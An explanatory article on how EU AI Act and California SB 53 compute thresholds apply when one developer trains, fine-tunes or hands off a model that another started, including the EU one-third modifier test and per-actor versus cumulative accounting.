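# Counting training compute when AI models are merged, trained further or passed between developers

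## What does a training-compute threshold count?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A developer whose AI model took more operations than that to train has duties that other developers lack, which may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities, or reporting serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced models, sets one at 10^26. The count is simple when one company trains one model from start to finish, but it becomes disputed when a partly trained model changes hands, when someone merges separately trained models, or when one party resumes training that another began.

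### Training and its unit of account

An AI model of the kind these laws target is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. To train the model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error in the output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large body of data. Whoever holds the weights can run the model or train it further. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and training can resume from a checkpoint on any large enough set of machines, including somebody else's.

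Language models are usually trained in stages. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge and varied collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions politely or writing code. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or a program score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model that any further training starts from is called the base model.

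Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second and at that rate does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

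### Why legislators count operations

Legislators care about what a model can do, and they use the number of training operations as a proxy for it. Heim and Koessler give the standard argument for doing so. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls along regular curves, known as scaling laws, as its developer uses more compute in pre-training. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. These links are all loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

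Training compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, while a test of dangerous abilities has to wait for a model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the training data. A developer that evades the threshold by cutting compute while keeping its methods the same gets a worse model. Compute also rises with spending. Assuming an optimistic rental price for chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

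The computer scientist Sara Hooker disagrees with most of this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She points out that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and better methods explain much of the gain, and so does extra computation when a model is used, which a count of training operations leaves out. She finds that none of the policies justifies choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Instead of a fixed threshold, she proposes that regulators scrutinise the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that developers already try to cut the cost of compute, and a threshold gives them one more reason to use less.

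Later work has strengthened part of the objection. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that heavy computation at the time of use could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of models above it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

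The usual reply is that a threshold only selects which models to examine. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without some filter, a regulator would have to order expensive tests on every new model, which would hurt small firms most. The EU's AI Act partly follows this logic. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but the developer may submit evidence that its model does not.

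The reply seems right. Hooker compares Aya 23, a model from 2024, with BLOOM, from 2022. This is good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but weaker evidence that compute fails to sort models from the same year. However, a threshold is only useful as a filter if training compute is well defined. Hooker also says that existing legislation leaves details such as "fractured pre-training" (pre-training done in pieces) unspecified, and the reply does not address this.

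### Two ways to estimate the number

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out two standard methods. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The Commission's example is an image-generating model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, on chips with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. That gives 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP. At the same utilisation, a developer with 10,000 of the newer Nvidia H100 chips would need a little over three weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 would take close to eight months,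 or the same three weeks with ten times as many chips.

The other method starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (here, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens (words and word fragments). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Running the token through the model takes roughly two, and working out the corrections to the weights takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The shortcut suits large dense language models, in which every weight is used to process every token. It overestimates compute for models that use only some of their weights at a time, unless P counts only the active weights.

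Both results are sums. If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission has the developer apply the hardware formula to each period and add up the results. The same addition works if another company owns the chips used in later periods, because neither formula includes ownership. The formulas can therefore be used to total the compute for any stretch of training, but legislators have to define which stretch counts.

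### What goes into the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. The Commission's general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Pre-training and fine-tuning count, as does reinforcement learning, because it changes the weights. The compute used to generate synthetic data (training examples produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one) also counts if the developer keeps the data private. A developer that generates 100 such examples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

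The Commission does not count compute used for evaluations or for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. It also excludes compute used for research that only added to the staff's knowledge, and for generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain. Most of these exclusions follow a rough principle that compute counts if it shaped the weights but not if it only informed people. Some fit that principle badly, particularly the exclusion for distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs.

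Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent to the total (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that a new count for every fine-tuned version would overwhelm companies and regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still gives under 1 per cent as typical for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can add a larger share, and developers of "reasoning" models have used far more compute on it since 2024. Counting only pre-training would also let a second developer do a very large amount of further training on a model, call it fine-tuning, and add nothing to the official total.

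In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) instead propose counting all the compute a project uses on the way to the final system, including discarded branches, because a narrow definition would encourage developers to move work outside it. Their two main exemptions are work done purely to reduce risks to society and resources that others have already released openly. The second exemption could exclude a great deal of compute when a developer builds on a freely downloadable model.

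### Where the lines stand in 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. California's governor later vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that also relied on one, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. The main thresholds are now 10^25 operations in the EU and, in the United States, the 10^26 in California's SB 53.

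Frontier models now exceed both thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is fifty times the European threshold and five times the Californian one. The current frontier is probably higher. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so either growth has slowed or the companies with larger runs have not disclosed their compute.

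The number of models above the training-compute thresholds is growing too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 with more than 10^26.

The method of counting hardly affects whether the very largest models exceed the threshold. At least five developers would have to share a run of 5 × 10^26 operations for none of them to use more than 10^26. The dispute concerns models closer to the threshold, which two developers could train without either exceeding it.

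### One model, two developers

Suppose developer A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and passes the checkpoint to developer B, who trains it with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold of 10^26, although neither company used that much itself. The same happens with the European threshold if every number is divided by ten. The transfer of the checkpoint is a handoff, whether by sale, licence, partnership or open release. For B, A's 8 × 10^25 is inherited compute and B's own 6 × 10^25 is added compute. The model's lineage is all the training runs and earlier models whose weights went into it, in this case one run by A and one by B.

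A legislator can count this in two ways. Cumulative-lineage accounting adds up all the compute in the lineage, whoever used it, which gives 1.4 × 10^26. Per-actor accounting counts only the compute that one legal person used, which gives 8 × 10^25 for A and 6 × 10^25 for B.

Which compute total a threshold should count depends on the reason for having one. If compute stands in for capability, the lineage total is the natural measure, because a model's abilities rest on all the training it received and a change of owner doesn't weaken the model. If compute stands in for a company's means, and so for its ability to bear the cost of compliance, the compute each company used is a better measure. The two totals are the same when a single firm does all the training, so there was little need to choose between them in early arguments about thresholds.

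A statute that deals with handoffs has to settle whether the model is covered and, if so, who has the duties. Per-actor accounting settles both questions. In this case the model is not covered and nobody has any duty, although an identical model from a single firm would be covered. Cumulative-lineage accounting settles only coverage. The model crosses 10^26 a third of the way through B's run, but the total does not determine who must then do the testing and reporting. A never had a model above the threshold and may have no say in what B does with the weights. B has the weights and can test them, but it may not know how much compute A used, and it paid for less than half of the total.

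A legislator can use one number to decide whether a model is covered and another to decide who is responsible for it. The European Commission's guidelines use cumulative compute to decide whether the model is covered, but a second developer generally becomes responsible only if its own training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

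## Under EU rules, who answers for a model that a second developer trained further?

The EU attaches duties to the "provider" of a model, so a second developer answers for the model it trained further only if it counts as a provider. Article 3(3) of the AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or commissions one, and then releases it on the market under its own name or brand, whether free or for payment. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission applies the term to models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. If company B trains company A's model further and sells the result, both companies have developed something, and Article 3(3) has no rule for that case.

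B's duties as a provider would depend on the class of model. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Unless the model is free and open-source, the provider must also keep technical documentation and inform firms that build products on the model. Article 51 classifies a model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which are presumed when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models, open-source or not, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Under Article 52, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it.

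Three recitals (explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble) address further training. Recital 97 recognises that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification. Recital 111 describes cumulative compute as covering pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning "prior to deployment". None of them specifies how much the second developer must do before it becomes a provider.

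The Commission answered this question in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission alone enforces these duties and will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Some cross-references in the guidelines give the wrong paragraph numbers, so section numbers are more reliable.

### When the same developer carries on training

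Under section 2.2 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything done to the model afterwards by the provider or on its behalf is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

A provider's count therefore never resets. If A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and adds 2 × 10^24 a year later, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and A must notify the Commission. Under Section 2.3.2, providers estimate their compute before the large run begins and, if the estimate is below 10^25, keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's lifecycle. The Commission clearly doesn't read "prior to deployment" in recital 111 as ending the count at release, though A might argue for that reading.

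Another company's changes fall under a separate test unless that company acts for the provider, so the contract between the two matters a great deal. Suppose again that A used 9 × 10^24 and B used 2 × 10^24. If B trained the model as A's contractor, all the compute counts towards A's model and A must notify. If A was B's contractor, B becomes the provider when it places the model on the market, and the total is again 1.1 × 10^25. The separate test applies only if A made the model on its own account and B then trained it further independently. The Commission decides case by case who modified a model, and it treats control over the weights as a possibly important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online interface. It also decides case by case who provides a model that a consortium commissioned.

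### A third of the original

Under the separate test in section 3.2, an independent company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier. The "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

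The Commission chose a relative line because the same modification costs more compute on a larger model. Under the shortcut 6 × P × D (P for weights, D for tokens), the ratio of B's compute to A's is

(6 × P × D_B) ÷ (6 × P × D_A) = D_B ÷ D_A

The number of weights cancels out, so for an ordinary language model, B becomes a provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as A did. The Commission wanted to treat models equally whatever their size, and a fixed compute threshold would make someone modifying a large model a provider after far fewer training examples than someone modifying a small one.

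The cancellation also means that the more tokens A used to train its model, the more B can add. The guidelines' annex lists one model with 1.7 billion weights and 36 trillion training tokens, and another with 2.5 billion weights and 12 trillion tokens. A modifier could train the smaller model on 12 trillion more tokens without becoming a provider, but the larger one on only 4 trillion. This makes sense if new data changes a well-trained model less. However, the Commission says only that it expects a third to bring a significant change, and gives no test results to support a third over a quarter or a half.

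The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a draft that its AI Office published in April 2025, proposed fixed thresholds instead. Anyone who used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3 × 10^24, to modify a systemic-risk model would have become a provider of one. The difference is large for the largest models. A third of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about 1.7 × 10^26, so under the final rule a modifier could use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on a model of that size, fifteen times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and stay under the one-third limit.

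The Commission gives separate reasons for moving duties to a modifier above the line. Changes on this scale may matter to regulators and to firms that build on the model, which justifies requiring documentation. They also probably involve a lot of new data, which justifies requiring a copyright policy and a data summary. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This last reason fits poorly with a line set relative to the original model's compute, since A could hardly foresee the effects of a 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP training run by another developer either.

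If the resulting model has no systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The modifier must document its changes and new training data, summarise that data and apply its copyright policy to it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The Commission expects few modifiers to have either set of duties at present, and its *General FAQ* says they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

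### B adds less than a third

Suppose A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and licenses it to B, an independent company, which adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. A's model did not pass 10^25, and B's training isn't part of that model's lifecycle because B did not act for A. B's addition is 22 per cent of the original, which is under a third. Neither company appears to have to notify the Commission, although A would have had to if it had done the additional training itself.

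The gap is narrow for a single handoff. B must add enough compute to take the total past 10^25 but no more than a third of what A used, which is possible only if A used more than 7.5 × 10^24 (7.5 plus a third of 7.5 is 10). A must also have stopped at or below 10^25, so the largest total in the gap is about 1.33 × 10^25. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30 per cent margin of error, which is nearly as wide as the gap. A chain of several handoffs could take the total further.

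The April 2025 draft would have closed the gap. A condition in section 3.2.2 would have made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original compute plus its own exceeded 10^25 FLOP and it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks, since A had no duty to do so while its model was below the threshold. This reasoning still seems right. The final guidelines omit the condition without explanation.

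The Commission could still try to treat B as a provider. The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities only above 10^25, so the Commission could argue that taking a model past that threshold is a significant change. B would have a strong reply, because the Commission removed a rule that treated it as one and then told companies in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third.

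B might also become responsible for the model by selling it under its own name or trademark. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules suggests that this may happen even below the line. This fits the wording of Article 3(3), but a strict reading would turn every firm that lightly fine-tunes and rebrands a model into a provider, which the Commission says it wants to avoid.

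The rules are clearer when A supplied the model outside the EU and unequivocally excluded its use on the EU market. Under section 3.1.3, a company that builds the model into a product sold in the EU is then the model's provider, with no minimum amount of further training. If B is that company, its count would presumably be the full 1.1 × 10^25.

If none of these arguments succeeds, it is unclear who answers for B's changes. Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines address this, and infers that responsibility stays with the original provider. A would then have to document B's changes, although the Act does not require B to tell A about them. Orrick recommends that A write reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into the licence. That is harder when A has released the weights openly, because a licence with too many conditions may no longer count as open-source under the Act,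 in which case A would lose its exemptions. Neither A's responsibility for the changes nor these licence terms would add B's compute to A's count towards the threshold.

### Can the Commission designate the model instead?

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4), it must conclude, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or with well below 10^25, can qualify regardless of who trained it.

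The Commission's power to designate a model fills only part of this gap. The Commission has to learn of the model first, and neither company has had to report it. It also has to establish the model's capabilities or impact itself, whereas above the threshold the Act presumes high-impact capabilities and the provider has to produce the evidence against them. Since the largest known training runs are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model at 1.1 × 10^25 may well not match the most advanced models. The duties also start later, when the Commission informs the provider of its decision rather than when the provider crosses 10^25.

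Designation also leaves open who the provider is. The Commission classifies the model, and the duties then fall on whoever provides it. If B is not a provider under section 3.2, the Commission would have to find that B's modification was significant after all, or impose the duties on A, which may never have seen B's version of the weights. Designation could bring B under the duties if the Commission first established that B's training had made the model much more capable, because the same evidence would show a significant change. When the Commission has only the compute figures, designation is a weak substitute for notification.

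### B adds more than a third

If B adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the same model, that is 44 per cent of the original compute, so B becomes the provider of the modified model. Section 3.2.2 of the guidelines, on modifiers with systemic-risk duties, applies only if the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, and A's was not. Whether B's model is in that class therefore depends on the ordinary 10^25 threshold and on whether B counts A's compute towards it.

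Under Annex A.1, when a developer builds on existing weights, for instance by starting its own training from them, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative total. (The same paragraph covers merged weights.) B's total is 1.3 × 10^25, so B must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, even though B itself used less than half of the threshold amount.

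Recital 109 does not seem to let B count only its own 4 × 10^24 operations. It limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, giving the example of adding to existing documentation, but Article 51 classifies the model. A developer also cannot sensibly test only its own share of a model's training for dangerous abilities. The April 2025 draft guidelines said explicitly that in such a case the modifier would assess and mitigate systemic risk anew for the whole modified model, using whatever information about the original was available. The final guidelines omit this, but it is hard to see how else B could comply.

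B's notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how B reached it, including any approximations. B may submit evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. At 1.3 × 10^25 it has a reasonable case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and regards "most advanced" as a moving standard. B cannot rely on the safeguards it has added to make this case, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence.

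A small difference in the compute B adds can change its duties. If B adds 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, it apparently has no provider duties, but if it adds 3.1 × 10^24, it has all the duties for models with systemic risk. The model is practically the same in both cases, with total training compute of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### B does not know A's figure

B's threshold is a third of the compute used to train A's model, a figure A may not disclose. If B cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, Section 3.2 sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model. Otherwise the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, where 10^23 is the rule-of-thumb minimum for a general-purpose model.

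In effect, the fallback treats A's model as the smallest in its class. For A's 9 × 10^24 model, the true threshold is 3 × 10^24, while the fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22, which is ninety times stricter.

| A's training compute (FLOP) | A third of it | B's line if A's figure is unknown | How much stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 2 times |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 times |
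| 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 times |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 50 times |

The fallback is harshest for models just under 10^25, where a single handoff can also take total compute past 10^25 without meeting the one-third test. If B adds 2 × 10^24 and knows A's figure, B is not a provider. If A doesn't disclose the figure, B's addition is sixty times the fallback threshold, so B becomes a provider and has to write the documentation. A faces no consequence under this rule for withholding the figure.

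The fallback also does little to reveal the large total. B now has duties as a provider, but whether these include the systemic-risk duties depends on a sum of 1.1 × 10^25 that B cannot calculate. B will probably document its modification and never notify anyone.

The Act only partly helps B find the compute figure. Providers must record their computational resources in the technical documentation they keep for the AI Office. The Commission's FAQ lists what they must give to firms building on the model. The list includes the architecture and parameters, and the type and origin of the training data, but not compute or the amount of data. B may therefore learn P but not D in the formula 6 × P × D. A buyer with any bargaining power should ask for the compute figure before it signs.

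Even a figure that A discloses may be the wrong one, because Annex A.1 has two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it is only the compute that directly contributed to updating the weights. For a systemic-risk model, and for deciding whether a model is one, it is the cumulative amount, which also includes work such as generating private synthetic data. If 2 × 10^24 of A's 9 × 10^24 was used to generate such data, A's model counts as 7 × 10^24 for the one-third test, and B's threshold drops from 3 × 10^24 to about 2.3 × 10^24. Adding 2.5 × 10^24 would then make B a provider, but B would wrongly conclude that it wasn't one if it used the cumulative figure. B needs both figures, the smaller for the one-third test and the cumulative one for the 10^25 test.

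### Revisions and enforcement

The Commission does not appear to have revised the rule. The download page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the text 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the date as 18 July 2026, which looks like a mistake. None of the changes Mondaq lists from the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in July 2026, concerns downstream modifiers.

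The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first formal requests for information went out that month. The lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set concerned the security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. None of the reported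 steps has yet tested the one-third threshold.

These rules may not be tested for some time. The AI Office has relied mainly on informal talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. A company that becomes a provider by modifying one of those older models now would presumably not get that extra time, because its own model is new to the market, so it could face duties before the original developer does. Draft procedural rules would give the Commission up to ten years to impose fines, because six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit, Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*.

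## Do American laws add up the compute of successive developers?

The American state laws on advanced AI models have no counterpart to the EU's one-third test. California, New York and Illinois all set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. The shared wording is modelled on California's SB 53, which suits a company that trains its own models from start to finish but fits poorly when one developer passes a model to another. On what seems to be the better reading, neither developer in the running example has any duties.

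### SB 53's two definitions

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) puts its duties on "frontier developers" of "frontier models", and each term has its own compute test. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who trained such a model or "initiated the training" of it, and who "has used, or intends to use" at least that much compute to train it.

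Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must tell the state within 15 days about critical safety incidents, such as a theft of weights that leads to injury, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. A "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers.

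### Is the final model a frontier model?

In the running example, where A used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and B added 6 × 10^25, the final model passes 10^26 only if A's compute is added to B's.

The wording favours counting A's compute when B trains A's model further. The basic definition depends on how much compute went into the model and doesn't specify who used it. B is "the developer" and A's model is the "preceding foundation model", so the original training run is most naturally A's run.

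The total of 1.4 × 10^26 seems the better count for B's model, because the California Legislature wrote "a preceding foundation model", while elsewhere in the act it wrote "its frontier models" when it meant a company's own. B could answer that "the developer" is the same person throughout, so the sentence only stops a company from leaving its own later training out of its total. B's model would then stand at 6 × 10^25 and would not be a frontier model. This reading is possible, partly because SB 53 never defines "developer" on its own.

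### Is B a frontier developer?

Even if the model passes the threshold, B has duties only if it also meets the definition of a frontier developer. That definition requires that "the person" has used or intends to use the threshold amount of compute, which suggests that each developer's compute is counted separately. On that reading, neither A nor B is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on the frontier model or tell the state when something goes wrong.

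The text can also be read cumulatively. B has to measure its compute against "the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)", which is the definition of a frontier model. That definition includes the original training run, so B's total would be 1.4 × 10^26. B would be a frontier developer from the day it started its run, because it already planned to take the total past 10^26. A would still have no duties.

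The text better supports the per-actor reading. If everyone who trains a frontier model were a frontier developer, the words "has used" would add nothing to the definition. The act also requires a yearly review of its definitions, partly so that "frontier developer" applies to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". The Legislature apparently expected that some developers of frontier models would not be at the frontier themselves. It also says in its findings that it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and that models from such companies may need further legislation.

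The main argument for the cumulative reading is that, on the per-actor reading, counting inherited compute would never change who has duties. Anyone who has personally used more than 10^26 operations on a model has a frontier model whether or not an earlier developer's share counts. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. However, the counting rule still has a use on the per-actor reading, because it makes a company that does all the training add its reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to its pre-training.

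The two readings give different answers in many cases besides the running example:

| A uses (FLOP) | B adds (FLOP) | Total | Is B a frontier developer if only its own compute counts? | If A's compute counts too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

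The last row shows the practical problem with the cumulative reading. SB 53 has no minimum-addition rule, so any further training of a model already above 10^26 FLOP could make someone a frontier developer. A bank with $2 billion in revenue that used 10^22 FLOP to adapt an openly released model would become a large frontier developer, and would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk or face a penalty. The transparency report would be less of a problem, because a frontier developer owes one only for a new model or a "substantially modified" version, and a light adaptation is probably neither. The framework requirement has no such exception. It is hard to believe that the Legislature meant to cover the bank, and a court could avoid that result by counting only the bank's own compute.

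A court could also hold that light fine-tuning is not "training" a frontier model, so the law would cover B but not the bank. That would be sensible, but the court would have to decide for itself which fine-tuning counts as training.

B would also struggle to comply with the cumulative reading, because it might not know A's figure. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to state training compute, and A would not have to publish a report anyway, because it never had a frontier model. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission provides a fallback threshold for a modifier that cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model.

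### Who will settle the question?

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large frontier developers. If B's revenue is below $500 million, the state has little reason to bring a case that would test the definition of a frontier developer. An employee might bring one first, because SB 53's whistleblower rules cover all frontier developers and allow employees to sue. If B punished a safety researcher for reporting a danger, B's obvious defence would be that it is not a frontier developer, and the court would have to decide whose compute counts.

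California could also amend the definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It must consider whether a person can tell before training starts that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour per-actor accounting, since B knows its own planned compute and a cloud provider can confirm it. The Department must also consider whether "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier, which favours counting the total compute. Applying its recommendations to the running example would show whether the Department has noticed that the two definitions can give different answers.

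### What "initiated the training" adds

A has no duties on either reading, even though it "initiated the training" of the model that B finished. A person who initiated the training has duties only if they have also used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute, and A stopped at 8 × 10^25 with no plan to do more.

The phrase also brings forward the date on which a company becomes a frontier developer. A company that starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations qualifies at the start, rather than when the run passes 10^26. The phrase makes it harder, too, for a company to avoid that status by hiring someone else. If A pays B to do the last part of the training as a contractor, A has initiated the training and can fairly be said to use B's compute, just as it uses the compute it rents from a cloud provider. A's total is then 1.4 × 10^26. As under the European rules, the contract between the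 two companies can decide the outcome.

A developer's status can also change with its intentions. Suppose A planned to use 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP by itself, but stopped at 8 × 10^25 and sold the checkpoint. While A had that plan, it seems to have been a frontier developer. After the sale it neither "has used" nor "intends to use" enough compute, so it apparently stops being one. A regulator investigating after the sale would need A's planning documents to show that A had ever had duties. SB 53 does not require a company to register its plans or keep records of them, although a company below the threshold would presumably want evidence of what it had intended.

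### Affiliates, handovers and sales

The California Legislature defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another person. It uses the term only in the revenue test for large frontier developers. The compute test, two subdivisions earlier, refers to "the person". Since the Legislature included affiliates in one test and not the other, a court would probably infer that it left their compute out on purpose.

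This matters if A and B belong to the same parent company. On the per-actor reading, neither subsidiary is a frontier developer, and their combined revenue is irrelevant because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer. The state could argue that the parent "used" the compute of both subsidiaries or initiated the whole run. That argument would be reasonable if the parent planned and paid for the training, but the text contains no express rule to that effect.

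The definition of "deploy" creates a further gap when A's model is already above the threshold. A must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. Deploying includes making the model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", but not giving it to a third party mainly for "developing or evaluating" it. Suppose A trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and gives the checkpoint to B, which adds 6 × 10^25 and releases the result. A can say that it handed over the checkpoint for development and so deployed nothing, and B can say that it used only 6 × 10^25. The public then gets a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total and no transparency report. A is still a frontier developer and has to report incidents involving "its frontier models", but it is unclear whether B's version is one of them.

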